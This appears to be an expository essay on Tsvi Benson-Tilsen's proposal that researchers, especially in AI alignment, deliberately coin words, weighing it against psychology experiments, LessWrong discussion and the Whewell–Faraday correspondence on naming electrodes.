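# Deliberate lexicogenesis: Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's proposal to coin words as an aid to research

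## What the essay proposes and where it came from

Lexicogenesis is the creation of new words. Most of it is unplanned, as when a child who has no word for whiskers says "nose-beard", or traders bring home a foreign name along with the goods. Some is deliberate. The nineteenth-century scholar William Whewell coined "scientist", "ion", "anode" and "cathode" because the science of his day needed them. In May 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), published *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis* on his blog and on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The essay proposes that people working on hard new problems should get better at coining words deliberately and should help one another do it.

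The proposal starts from the common annoyance of noticing something while working on an unfamiliar subject and finding no word for it. The person can describe it in a long phrase every time, borrow a word that half fits, or let the thought go. Benson-Tilsen thinks people let such thoughts go far more often than they realise, and that this hinders research into new subjects. He calls the essay speculative and warns that he is not a linguist and speaks only English.

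His work partly explains why the problem struck him. In June 2017 he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, where he worked on what the Foresight Institute's profile *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* calls the foundations of rational agency. That includes logical uncertainty (how a reasoner should treat mathematical statements it can't yet prove or disprove) and the question of what decision-making procedure an agent would still endorse after thinking about it. Researchers in this area have few instruments or specimens to work with. Much of their job is deciding what "agent", "value" or "decision" ought to mean, and a bad word can do real damage to that work. Benson-Tilsen grants that in many other sciences pipettes and microscopes accomplish far more than armchair reasoning.

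He has since changed fields. The podcast Doom Debates reports in *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025) that after seven years at MIRI he co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human germline engineering, meaning changes to the genes that children inherit. He had concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve alignment, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* His new work is still connected to the essay, which described the lack of good words as one of many bottlenecks to difficult thinking, because the genomics project addresses another of those bottlenecks.

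### What counts as lexicogenesis

Benson-Tilsen defines lexicogenesis as the creation of new words, and he emphasizes deliberate creation by speakers who find their existing language lacking. At any moment, he writes, a language can lack a word for a role in speaking and thinking that some word should fill. In one small, typical case, he wanted a name for the set of all possible worlds, meaning the ways things could have gone. The nearest technical term, "sample space", comes from probability theory and means the set of possible outcomes of a random process. A day later he remembered that people in his circle freely attach "-space" to other nouns, as in "mindspace", so he could say "worldspace", a word someone else had already come up with.

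Benson-Tilsen uses "lexicogenesis" to mean the making of new language in general, including phrases, punctuation, grammatical constructions, new uses of old words, and new morphemes (the smallest pieces of language that carry meaning, such as "un-" or "-ness"). This broad definition lets him avoid saying what a word is, which linguists find difficult. For example, "apartment building" looks like two words, but English speakers stress it as one. He avoids the standard term, "neology", partly because he dislikes its sound. He also thinks it draws attention to the social event of a new word entering a community, while he is interested in the work of the person trying to find one.

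This looseness is a problem because an argument for inventing new notation doesn't automatically support inventing new nouns. Some of his best examples of progress through language concern notation, such as the change from writing algebra in sentences to writing it in symbols.

Benson-Tilsen sees no general need for more English words, and he limits the proposal by purpose. It excludes words coined for art or fun, though he says he enjoys them, and words coined for advertising, which he dislikes. It also excludes constructed languages such as Esperanto, because he wants additions that fit into a language people already speak and think in. Nor does he propose restricting what existing words may mean. He thinks it would be both impossible and undesirable, for instance, to make "un-" mean only "not" and stop people from using it for undoing an action.

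One test underlies nearly all of these exclusions, and Benson-Tilsen calls it the gold standard. There should be a sentence that somebody wants to say and that is clumsy without the new word. He can use this test to answer the suspicion that people coin words to look clever, because "electron" passes easily and much private vocabulary would fail. The test is hard for anyone else to apply because only the speaker can tell how badly the sentence needed the word. Speakers also tend to judge their own words too favorably.

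### Two claims

The essay makes two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that people could help each other coin words. Someone stuck for a term could describe the idea to others, who know words, languages and metaphors that they don't. The second is that this could grow into what Benson-Tilsen calls a craft, a set of methods and skills that people refine together and pass on, so that a practised coiner would reliably do better than a beginner.

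Benson-Tilsen treats shared effort and shared craft together for most of the essay and separates them only near the end, in a list of objections. An imagined critic accuses him of a motte and bailey, which means arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. He replies "Fair enough" and concedes that "the point about shared effort is more solid than the point about shared craft." Elsewhere he says that if coining is an individual creative act, perhaps there can be no shared craft, and that he does not know what one would look like or how to grow it.

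The concession is right, and it matters for judging the rest. Mutual help requires only that different people know different things, which nobody disputes. For coining to be a craft, people must get better at it with practice, carry that improvement from one idea to the next, and be able to teach it to others. Benson-Tilsen's evidence for this is mainly his own impression that he is doing "a beginner version" of certain skills, and his observation that linguists know a lot about word formation that he does not. These are reasons to try, but they do little to show that the attempt would work.

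Much of what Benson-Tilsen asks for is modest. He suspects that many people would gladly coin words for one another's ideas, but that each wrongly assumes the others are not interested. Saying so in public would remove that obstacle, whether or not a craft of coining words ever developed.

### Alignment as a field short of words

Alignment researchers often describe their field as preparadigmatic. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science works within a paradigm, a set of accepted achievements from which its practitioners learn which questions to ask, how to investigate them and what would count as an answer. A preparadigmatic field does not yet have a paradigm. Kuhn's example was electricity in the early eighteenth century, when nearly every important experimenter held a different view of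 what it was. People apply the label to alignment because its researchers still disagree about what the central problem is, how much experiments on today's models can tell them about more powerful ones, and what a solution would look like.

Benson-Tilsen writes of the edge of knowledge, or the edge of thinking, rather than of preparadigmatic fields. He compares existing knowledge to an island. Near the middle, everything has a name, and the names divide things up sensibly. Near the shore, names are missing or group things that should be separate. This is close to Kuhn's idea, but a preparadigmatic field lacks agreement among its members, whereas a person at the edge lacks words. That can happen even in the most settled sciences. Mathematicians, for example, have secure standards of proof and still coin terms all the time. The proposal therefore does not depend on alignment being preparadigmatic,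 although a field in that state has more places than most where words are missing or inadequate.

It certainly coins a lot. Benson-Tilsen reports that most of the people he knows in alignment invent words for the concepts they work with, and he links to more than twenty occasions on which one of the field's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, publicly asked for a word he was missing. Among the coinages he lists are these:

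- **Mesa-optimizer:** a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it for. The coiners took "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".
- **HCH:** short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of that person, each of whom can consult further copies.
- **ELK:** "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer for themselves.

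Two of the three are initialisms, as are most of the others he gives. This is a little awkward, since he writes elsewhere that he dislikes the word "neologism" partly because it reminds him of "clunky forgettable initialisms". A newcomer could at least guess that "mesa-optimizer" has to do with optimizing, but could guess nothing from "HCH". The list is good evidence that alignment researchers feel a need for new words and coin them. It is much weaker evidence that the words they coin are good, though Benson-Tilsen could fairly reply that their quality is what he is complaining about.

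### Earlier writing about words on LessWrong

Writers on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, had long been interested in language, but mostly with suspicion. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum in the late 2000s, had written a series called "A Human's Guide to Words" about how words mislead thinkers. Its summary, "37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong", dates from March 2008, according to *Philosophy of Language* on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Benson-Tilsen lists five of the warnings alongside three ways in which words can be right. Yudkowsky had cautioned, for example, that when people label something, they make an inference and hide that they have made it. Someone who calls an animal a "bird" quietly assumes that it lays eggs. Benson-Tilsen answers that the label also lets people carry all those assumptions in a single syllable. Yudkowsky had also warned against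 arguing over definitions once everyone understands what everyone else means. Benson-Tilsen replies that people have a feel for elegance in concepts, as programmers have for elegance in code, and that a quarrel about a definition may come from that feel.

Yudkowsky's warnings still apply despite these additions. A label is both useful and risky because it hides an inference, so anyone who accepts Benson-Tilsen's point about the usefulness of labels has also accepted Yudkowsky's about their risk.

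People disagree about how much of Yudkowsky's view was new. Some online critics, many of them philosophy students, have called it a reinvention of twentieth-century philosophy. After offering bounties for clear precedents, Reason (2021) tried to settle the question in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, but gave up on a full answer, partly because Yudkowsky openly credits several of his sources, among them the pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James. Reason found that academic philosophers had reached similar conclusions earlier by a different route, and that some had moved on to "conceptual engineering", which means redesigning a concept to make it more useful for the problem at hand. Conceptual engineering is the closest academic relative of Benson-Tilsen's project, but it mostly repairs the concepts behind words already in use, while he mostly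 wants words for ideas that have none.

Benson-Tilsen takes a section title and a form of argument from a second Yudkowsky post, "A Sense That More Is Possible". Yudkowsky claimed that no formidable shared art of rationality exists because people have no sense that one could. Benson-Tilsen says the same of word-making, and compares himself to someone trying to persuade a monk who has never left his monastery that knowing how to navigate a new place is useful. The argument can explain why a possible craft hasn't appeared, but it can't show that the craft is possible, because an impossible one wouldn't have appeared either.

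### Reception

GreaterWrong's *language and linguistics* page lists the essay with 71 points and five comments. A 2020 LessWrong post on conceptual engineering, a related subject, drew 50 comments. Length may explain some of the difference, since Benson-Tilsen's essay has a listed reading time of 61 minutes and the other post 21.

The five comments appear to come from two readers and Benson-Tilsen himself. One reader took up the invitation and coined "oobleck-boundaries" for personal boundaries that are soft and open until somebody pushes on them, an idea they had repeatedly tried and failed to get across. Oobleck is a mixture of cornstarch and water that stiffens under force. Apparently it was Benson-Tilsen who replied that he had once independently come up with "oobleck" for a similar idea.

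The second reader doubted that everyone thinks in words and was surprised that the essay didn't mention dath ilan, a fictional world of Yudkowsky's whose inhabitants have worked hard to optimize their language. The story's hero, stranded in another world, gets irritated whenever the local language has no short word for an important concept. Benson-Tilsen had not come across that aspect of the fiction. It could not have served as evidence for his proposal because it is invented, and he had ruled out designing an entire language.

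He also set up a chat group for people who wanted new words or wanted to help coin them, first on Zulip and later, according to an edit in the essay, on Discord.

By May 2026, one later LessWrong post and five comments had linked to the essay. The post, *The Ease Disease* (November 2025), is by Benson-Tilsen and treats making do with existing words as one case of a general habit of taking the easy way. He also wrote at least one of the comments, replying to Thane Ruthenis, who asked in *Is Building Good Note-Taking Software an AGI-Complete Problem?* (2025) whether software that truly helps researchers organise their ideas would be as hard to build as a general artificial intelligence. He argued that people should look for mental tools before software, and that lexicogenesis was the one to look at. Another commenter there, Yaroslav Granowski, also complained that thinking produces concepts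 for which one has no words, but he hoped to handle them as programmers do, by freely creating new identifiers in a logical language.

Lorxus's post *seven ish words from my thought language*, which is not among those links, may be the closest thing to the proposal in practice. Lorxus thanks Benson-Tilsen for encouragement and describes seven words that English ought to have, including one for being silent because one has too many things to say and another for a victory only just worth what it took to win. Lorxus defines each word carefully but coins almost none of them, leaving bracketed descriptions where the words would go. Some readers suggested existing words, such as "gridlocked" for the first example.

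## How a new word is supposed to help a person think

Benson-Tilsen begins by arguing that English can seem to have enough words even if it lacks many useful ones, because named ideas come to mind much more easily than nameless ones. Someone who listed some useful ideas and looked for a word for each would find one for nearly every idea, however many nameless ideas the list left out. Benson-Tilsen calls this survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that got through a filter. He sees signs of the missing ideas whenever people remark that there isn't a good word for something and move on.

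This answers one objection but doesn't show how much is lost. Nobody can examine a forgotten idea, and some were surely no good. A researcher could estimate the loss indirectly by writing down every thought that lacked a word, however long the description, and checking a month later how many had been worth keeping. Benson-Tilsen reports no such count.

### Seeing more of a leaf

To show how a vocabulary helps a person notice more and tell other people more, Benson-Tilsen imagines himself as a "feral botanist", who wants to study plants but has never learned the terms. In a photograph of a tropical plant, he sees a curled dark green leaf with red veins, where a trained botanist sees "supervolute vernation and leaf blades with scalariform secondary venation". This means that each new leaf comes out rolled in a spiral with one edge tucked inside the other, and that its side veins run parallel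 and evenly spaced, like the rungs of a ladder.

Benson-Tilsen thinks everyone is like the feral botanist when it comes to minds. He asks readers to imagine having no words for belief, desire or memory, and trying to explain why shoppers are suddenly buying so much toilet paper. People today can explain that, but he thinks they still lack the words to describe how minds come to determine the course of the world.

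But a botanist has also spent years looking at leaves, and that practice may matter more than the terms. Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland (2007) separated the two in *Language Is Not Just for Talking*. Volunteers looked at pictures of imaginary aliens, guessed whether to approach or avoid each one, and were told whether they were right. Everyone got the same practice, but after the feedback some volunteers also got a nonsense name for that kind of alien, such as "leebish". The name added no information, but these volunteers learned the categories faster. In a follow-up experiment, a nonverbal association did not help.

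Later studies support the effect but also show its limits. In *Consistent Verbal Labels Promote Odor Category Learning*, Norbert Vanek, Márton Sóskuthy and Asifa Majid (2021) trained two groups of people for four days to sort smells. The group whose made-up labels matched the categories more consistently became more accurate, although both groups had smelled the same things. But in *Words Can Slow Down Category Learning*, Aneta Brojde, Chelsea Porter and Eliana Colunga (2011) found that words hurt performance when people had to sort objects by texture or brightness. They suggest that because names for objects usually go with shape, a name draws attention to shape even when shape is irrelevant.

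These are good experiments, but they resemble teaching more than research. The experimenters had already decided what the categories were, and the volunteers practised until they learned them. A researcher on a new subject has no one to say which answers are right, and may name a grouping that turns out to be useless. The results support using words to teach a distinction that somebody has already found, but provide little evidence about whether words help anyone find a new one.

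### Getting back to an idea

Benson-Tilsen's next argument concerns memory. He says that hard thinking sometimes becomes unusually productive for a few minutes or hours. Old questions reopen, half-formed concepts connect, and more possibilities appear than the thinker can follow. The thinker attends to a few and loses track of the rest. Someone repairing an engine can leave the parts on a bench overnight, but someone thinking about the nature of agency has nothing physical to leave out. A name gives that person a way to return to a thought and continue it.

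The advantage of a name over a notebook entry must be that the thinker can use the idea inside another idea without unpacking it. Benson-Tilsen explains this with a comparison from programming. Early programmers relied heavily on an instruction called "goto", which sent the computer to some other line of the program. In a long program, the jumps became so tangled that nobody could tell which part affected which, a problem known as spaghetti code. Programmers solved it by dividing programs into subroutines, which are named blocks of instructions that each do one job. Once a subroutine works, the programmer can use it by name and stop thinking about what is inside. Programmers create and name subroutines as they go, and Benson-Tilsen imagines a thinker who could do the same with thoughts. He compares someone who can use only existing words to a programmer who has only the subroutines already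 supplied, and who can add another only by laboriously rewriting the compiler, the program that translates code for the machine.

The comparison is helpful, but it overstates the role of names. Spaghetti code had names too, since a goto also jumped to a label. The improvement came from drawing a firm boundary around each block, and naming a vague idea doesn't draw one. A subroutine also does the same thing every time the program calls it, whereas a word may bring back a slightly different thought from one day to the next. Benson-Tilsen's advice allows for this. He notes that programmers first write a rough version that works, and turn a piece of it into a separate unit only when they notice they are repeating it. He wants people to coin words in the same way, after looking at many concrete examples and only when the sentences they want to write need a word.

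### Two allies

Duncan Sabien, another LessWrong writer, had made a similar case four months earlier. He had noticed that about a fifth of the essays he planned to write would each introduce a new term, and he wanted to answer in one place the complaint that he was just making up names for things. The title of his post, *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* (January 2023), refers to the hypothesis that the structure of a language shapes how its speakers perceive and sort their experience. Sabien makes five claims:

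1. People who notice a new distinction naturally make a term for it.
2. People who meet a new term often become able to make the distinction.
3. Members of a culture can therefore trade distinctions, which is much cheaper than discovering each one alone.
4. Distinctions that a language does not track get lost.
5. Turning new distinctions into terms is one of the most productive ways to improve human reasoning.

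Sabien illustrates the trade with three people who each discover one distinction and teach it to the other two. Each gains three concepts for roughly the work of one and a half discoveries. The figures are only illustrative, but the claim that learning a distinction takes less work than discovering it is plausible and fits the experiments with aliens and smells. His claim about loss is close to Benson-Tilsen's survivorship argument, though his explanation is more cautious. He says that without separate words for whispering, murmuring, mumbling and muttering, a person would find it harder to keep the differences in mind, and a culture would find it much harder.

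Sabien's best evidence that words can teach a distinction is his own experience with Nonviolent Communication, a method in which speakers keep their feelings separate from the story they tell about what caused them. For example, it rules out "You betrayed me" because "betrayed" asserts something about the other person's conduct. Sabien found the rules stilted at first, but after four or five hours of practice over a couple of weeks, he began to feel that the forbidden sentences weren't quite true. The feeling lasted after he had mostly stopped using the method.

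Sabien also has to explain why lists of invented words for unnamed emotions, such as "sonder", annoy him and are soon forgotten. He says a new term takes almost no effort to learn when it fits a distinction the learner is already making, and that only other terms are a burden. This is in tension with his claim that terms teach new distinctions, because the people who learn a word most easily then have the least to learn from it. The words that change how someone thinks are likely to take more effort to learn. Sabien does allow for terms of uncertain value, which he reserves for deliberate study, as he did with Nonviolent Communication.

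Sabien's post reprints a March 2021 Twitter thread by Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, where Benson-Tilsen worked. Soares says that clarity often comes from many small shifts in viewpoint, after which the old phrasings no longer feel right. People in his circle say "my model of Alice wouldn't like that" where others would say "I don't think Alice would like that". He thinks the odd phrasing separates a person from that person's picture of the world. It also makes it easier for Alice to disagree, because she can say the model is wrong without telling the speaker "you are wrong". Soares suspects that people who regularly express such thoughts in words that ignore this distinction will gradually lose it.

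Soares mostly describes how changes in thought lead to changes in speech. He admits that bystanders may pick up the phrase without the thinking behind it. If so, hearing "my model of Alice" is weak evidence that the speaker is keeping anything separate, and teaching people to say it may achieve little by itself. His worry about losing a distinction does concern the effect of words on thought, but he offers it as a suspicion.

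### Whether thinking needs the words

Benson-Tilsen lists several objections to his own argument and readily concedes points in reply. One imagined critic accuses him of copying the outward signs of good science. New words accompany discoveries, the critic says, but the discoveries come from experiments, observation and skill. Benson-Tilsen calls this "clearly somewhat true" but answers that experimenters still need concepts to decide what to look for. The critic then says that the hard part must be wrestling with the ideas. Benson-Tilsen replies, "This might be right", and appeals to the hypothesis that finding ideas and finding words for them are connected.

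Some historical evidence supports the critic. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, points out in *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages* that good notation has usually developed alongside discoveries and seldom before them. James Clerk Maxwell first published his theory of electromagnetism as twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside and others later reduced to the four that physicists use now. The shorter version made later work easier, but Maxwell had worked out the theory without it. This suggests that coining words helps most in the middle of an investigation, when people know enough to tell which things they keep needing to say.

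Another objection is that human thought is already general, so other people could think whatever an expert coiner could, about as well, without the new word. Benson-Tilsen replies that people are mentally lazy. They put off forming a new concept for as long as an old one will do, and they would do this less if coining were easier. Branwen's essay may contain a better answer. Any full programming language can express whatever another can, but the length of the program varies enormously. A text search that is short in regular expressions, a compact notation for finding patterns, would take a long program in Brainfuck, which has very few commands. Likewise, a thought that is possible in principle without a new word may be too long for a person to hold in mind all at once.

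People can, however, do a lot of thinking without words. *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, some of whom can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. When a reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay mentioned people who say they don't think in words, he answered that even someone solving a geometry problem in pictures is probably relying on concepts they have only because they once had words. The reader replied that a former colleague, one of the most elaborate arguers they knew, reported having no inner voice. Benson-Tilsen's answer could still hold for her, and for the patients, who had language before their injuries. But the claim is then that words may be needed to acquire a concept without being needed to use it, while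 the picture of a thinker juggling named ideas in the heat of the moment assumes that the thinker is using the words.

Another objection concerns polysynthetic languages, such as Inuktitut, whose speakers build very long words out of many morphemes and can often say in one word what takes an English speaker a sentence. If a good supply of combinable pieces helps people think, these speakers ought to be much better at difficult thinking. Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect that they are. He imagines that their morphemes are no better suited to abstract subjects than anyone else's, and that they have no special skill at inventing new ones on the spot. If he is wrong about both, he says, he would predict that they do think better, other things being equal. This is one of the few places where he says what evidence would count against him, though he did not look for any.

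Languages designed to improve thinking have a poor record. According to *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*, neither Lojban, which has a rationalised vocabulary and grammar, nor E-Prime, which is English without the verb "to be", has made its users noticeably more rational or intelligent. But chemists, physicists and programmers benefit enormously from their specialised languages. Branwen argues that this is because a specialised language stores what people in the field have already found out, by making the things they often need to say short, while a language for every purpose can store only weak, general knowledge. This supports Benson-Tilsen's plan to coin words for particular problems, but counts against his broader hope that a richer general stock of morphemes would make people better thinkers.

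### When the word gets in the way

Describing something in words can also impair a person's memory of it. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, after Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler's *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990). They showed people a video of a bank robbery, then had some describe the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

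Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in dozens of laboratories for a *Registered Replication Report*, having fixed the procedure in advance. Describing the robber straight after the video lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, and describing him twenty minutes later lowered them by 16. Every line-up included the robber, so describing him might only have made people more reluctant to pick anyone. Brent Wilson, Travis Seale-Carlisle and Laura Mickes (2018) therefore added tests without him in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. They found that people who had described the face were worse at telling the guilty from the innocent after a delay, but not without one.

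So the effect is real, but faces are a special case. People recognise faces as wholes and have few words for the details, and a witness can't look again, whereas a mathematician who describes an idea badly can return to the examples. Studies of problem-solving are closer to research, but their results conflict. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks, 1993) found that having to put their thinking into words made people solve fewer puzzles that required a flash of insight, but had no effect on puzzles that could be solved step by step. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best, 2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance, and that people who had to explain their thinking did better than people who worked in silence.

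Benson-Tilsen accepts that overshadowing happens, and says that putting a half-formed thought into words often leaves it "clumsy, limp, and trite". He blames the words he already has. He argues that a new word has no history, so using it implies less strongly that the thing has been captured, and that a person who could coin words quickly and precisely might "punch through" to what lies behind them. None of these experiments tested coined words, so he may be right. But few coined words are as free of history as he suggests. He also wants a good word to hint at its meaning, usually by borrowing from words people already know.

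Logan Strohl, who teaches a method of close observation called naturalism, raised a different problem in a comment on Sabien's post. Suppose Sabien introduces the word "doobockle" for something that happens when people are wrong about their own preferences. Strohl would understand it at once and start noticing doobockle everywhere. But if Strohl had never thought hard about how people relate to their preferences, it would now be much harder to do so without taking doobockle for granted. Strohl calls what has been lost "original seeing", which means forming one's own distinctions from direct observation. Strohl still thinks people should share their terms, but in ways that leave readers more room to look for themselves.

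Another reader replied with a worse case, saying that a LessWrong post that divided curiosity into "open" and "active" kinds had "absolutely devastated" their ability to think about curiosity for at least a month. They thought the division was a poor fit, but they kept coming back to it whenever they tried to think about the subject, and eventually they stopped trying until it faded. They added that Strohl's own concepts were far more likely to have this effect on them than Sabien's.

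These reports come from two people, and Strohl says the problem may affect them more than most. Still, the experiments could not have detected what they describe, because a volunteer learning to sort aliens has no better categories to lose. The reports also bear on Benson-Tilsen's proposal more than his replies about overshadowing suggest, because those replies concern people who coin words for their own thoughts. In the shared effort he wants, other people would offer the words, along with their metaphors, perhaps before the thinker had finished looking.

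Sabien agreed with much of this but thought that original seeing has drawbacks. It takes both writer and reader far longer. People who are struggling to make sense of something can be demoralised by being told to work it out for themselves, especially when a simple idea would have got them unstuck. And if everyone sorted dogs into breeds from scratch, they would have trouble talking to one another about dogs. He guessed that most people would do best about "fifteen percent" of the way from his approach to Strohl's.

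## How to make a good word, and whether the skill can be shared

Benson-Tilsen's simplest advice to anyone who needs a word is to make one up and see whether they like it. Children coin words this way, and he compares it to chess, which people learn by playing. He also suggests more careful steps, which fit together into a procedure:

1. Write the sentence that needs the word, with a rough candidate or a phrase in brackets as a placeholder. Writing several such sentences helps to show what the word must do, or that the idea doesn't need one.
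2. Look for an existing word. Try synonyms of the near misses, and ask who else has probably had to talk about the same thing.
3. Boil the idea down to a few short words. That phrase may already be good enough.
4. Replace the words in the phrase with shorter morphemes from any language. "Together" has three syllables, but Latin "con-" and Greek "syn-" have one each.
5. Try the ways in which languages usually get new words, such as joining two words, borrowing one or stretching an old one by metaphor.
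6. Say the candidates aloud, work out what is wrong with each, and try again.

To illustrate the middle steps, he imagines that English has no word for one thing bringing another closer by pulling on it. The obvious short phrase is "pull toward", but the object separates the two words, as in "the magnet pulls the nail toward it". Latin has "ad-" for "toward", and "tract" means "pull", as in "contract", to pull together. Joining them gives "adtract", which is easier to pronounce as "attract".

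The example makes coining look easier than it is, because he knew the answer in advance. His own attempts have had mixed results. He wanted a valley's equivalent of "foothill", and was happy with "rimdale". He also built a system of names for powers of ten, with exponents from −50 to 50 in steps of a tenth, in which five billion was "sproyp" and two thousand was "plohg". "Somehow, mysteriously," he writes, he never found himself using them. The names followed a regular system, but he had skipped the first step in making a word.

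The fourth step depends on what Benson-Tilsen calls the morphemicon, the whole stock of morphemes available to a language or a group. He wants to enlarge it by importing morphemes from other languages and by freeing pieces of existing words for use in new ones. Biochemists took "-ase" from "diastase", an enzyme that breaks down starch, and used it to name lactase, which breaks down lactose. English speakers could revive "-fer", which survives in "refer", "defer" and "infer" but no longer forms new words. He suggests compiling a morphemicon that people could search by meaning. This would help with the fourth step, but a coiner must already know what the idea is before looking up its parts.

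### What makes a word good

Benson-Tilsen lists nearly twenty criteria for a good word and admits that they are "mutually incompatible". For example, a word should be short, because people have to say, write and remember it. But it should also be long, because short words are scarce, and giving one to a minor idea uses it up and makes the idea seem more important than it is. A coiner can reconcile these demands by making a word shorter the more often people will need it.

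A harder conflict is between making a word explain itself and making it last, because a name that explains more has more that can turn out to be wrong. Benson-Tilsen wants a word's form to hint at its meaning, at least to people who know the subject, but he also wants the word to remain useful after they learn more. "Vitamin" originally meant a vital amine, but most vitamins turned out not to be amines. "Hippocampus", the name of a part of the brain, comes from the Greek for a sea monster that was half horse. It describes only the shape of that part, which still looks like a seahorse, so the name has aged better but gives no clue to what the part does.

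"Mesa-optimizer" does fairly well by these criteria. It is short and memorable, and its prefix has been easy to reuse, as in "mesa-objective". But it differs by one letter from "meta-optimizer", which people in the same field also use, and most English speakers know a mesa as a flat-topped hill. It also implies that the model it describes searches for ways to reach its goal. If trained models turn out to pursue goals without anything much like a search, researchers will have to broaden the word's meaning or stop using it.

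He also thinks a word should resist drifting from its meaning. He says "AI safety" failed at this because it was meant to mean preventing AI from killing everyone, but lost that meaning as people applied it to other things. The term was probably hard to protect because it consists of ordinary words, so anyone making an AI product safer in any respect could reasonably use it. Some people now say "AI notkilleveryoneism". People are unlikely to borrow that for a milder purpose, but it is long and ugly, and he also wants words to be short and pleasant.

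### How Whewell helped Faraday

Benson-Tilsen mentions the words William Whewell coined in a single sentence, as proof that deliberate coining can succeed. Whewell's letters with Michael Faraday are better evidence than this brief mention, because they show the two men working out what they needed and rejecting candidates.

In the spring of 1834 Faraday was preparing a paper on electrolysis, the breaking up of a substance by an electric current. Chemists called the places where the current entered and left the substance "poles". Faraday disliked the word because it suggested that these places attracted particles as the poles of a magnet attract iron. He thought the forces acted inside the substance and the poles were only doors for the current. A friend, the physician Whitlock Nicholl, had already helped him come up with "electrode" and "electrolyte", but Faraday still wanted separate names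 for the surfaces where the current entered and left. He had been using "eisode" and "exode", from the Greek for a way in and a way out.

These names were clear, but they assumed that something flowed in at one side and out at the other, a picture Faraday suspected physicists would soon give up. On 24 April he wrote to Whewell at Trinity College, Cambridge, and asked for names that did not depend on any theory of electricity. He suggested using the Earth as a reference. If electric currents caused the Earth's magnetism, they would run from east to west, so one could imagine the substance lined up with them and name its surfaces after the two directions. The candidates included "eastode" and "westode", "oriode" and "occiode", and "anatolode" and "dysiode".

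Whewell answered the next day and recommended "anode" and "cathode", meaning a way up and a way down, which also suited the rising and setting sun. Faraday liked how the words sounded but reported that everyone he had shown them to at first took "anode" to mean "no way", because the Greek prefix "an-" can mean "without". He was leaning toward "dexiode" and "skaiode", from the Greek for right and left. Whewell defended his pair as genuine Greek words, and on 5 May he added "anion" and "cation" for the particles that travel to each side, and "ion" for both. Faraday had been calling these particles "zetodes". He adopted Whewell's names, and wrote on 15 May that colleagues had objected strongly until he held up "the shield of your authority".

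In the published paper, Faraday explained that any new discovery about electric currents would apply equally to the imagined currents in the Earth, so the names would still fit. In 1897, J. J. Thomson identified the electron. Electrons in a wire turned out to move in the opposite direction to the one physicists had assumed for the current, so "eisode", the way in, would have named the side where electrons leave, while "anode" stayed in use. The Earth was also a poor reference, since its magnetic field reverses over geological time, but by then people could use the word without thinking of the sunrise.

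This is strong evidence that two people can coin better words together than either would have alone. Faraday knew which implications the words had to avoid, but he had little formal education and needed someone who knew Greek. It is weaker evidence that coining words is a craft, although Whewell resembles the practised coiner Benson-Tilsen imagines. He had already suggested "Eocene", "Miocene" and "Pliocene" to the geologist Charles Lyell, and in 1840 he published a set of rules for scientific terms in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*. One rule is that terms should make it possible to state true general propositions simply and clearly, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's test of whether a sentence needs the word. "Scientists seem to have some craft," Benson-Tilsen writes; "where is it written down?" Whewell's rules are a partial answer. But nobody has shown that people who studied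 them coined better words, and Faraday's remark about authority suggests that a famous scholar's words had an advantage whatever their quality.

### Is there a craft?

Benson-Tilsen imagines some critics saying there is nothing to develop. In their view, a researcher who needs a term makes a nonce word, such as "good manifold" or "strong agency", and keeps thinking. A better word comes along later if anyone needs it. He replies that this "might be right" but fits only some of his experience. He often has to choose between doing without a good word and working hard to find one. He also finds that quick labels are easy to forget, confuse listeners, and don't bring to mind the idea or the questions around it.

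Another critic says that coining is just an ad hoc mixture of fitting morphemes together and thinking of metaphors. Benson-Tilsen again says this might be right, and he has little but his own experience to set against it. A third critic objects that anyone who constructs words deliberately will miss the constraints of a living language. Benson-Tilsen concedes that coiners need to see how people use their words. This undermines two of his own examples, because people who invent whole languages seldom get that feedback, and programmers, who get plenty of it, mostly reuse ordinary words.

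He has a better reply to the complaint that people are too busy. Programmers who write clumsy code to save time soon write more code that depends on it, until replacing it takes a great deal of work. A bad term spreads through a field's papers in the same way. This is a good reason to take more care over an important word early on, but it doesn't show that such care can be taught.

Individual enthusiasts have had little success getting their words adopted. In *PreDictionary*, the literary theorist Mikhail Epstein (2011) published 150 entries for words he had been coining since the early 1980s, including "dunch" for a snack between lunch and dinner. He calls such a word a "protologism" until other people take it up. He also recalls that the humorist Gelett Burgess offered about a hundred new words in a 1914 book, and that only "blurb" lasted. These cases show that a talent for inventing words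 is not enough to get people to use them. But neither is quite a fair test of Benson-Tilsen's idea, since both men were partly writing to entertain, and Epstein went looking for gaps in the language to fill.

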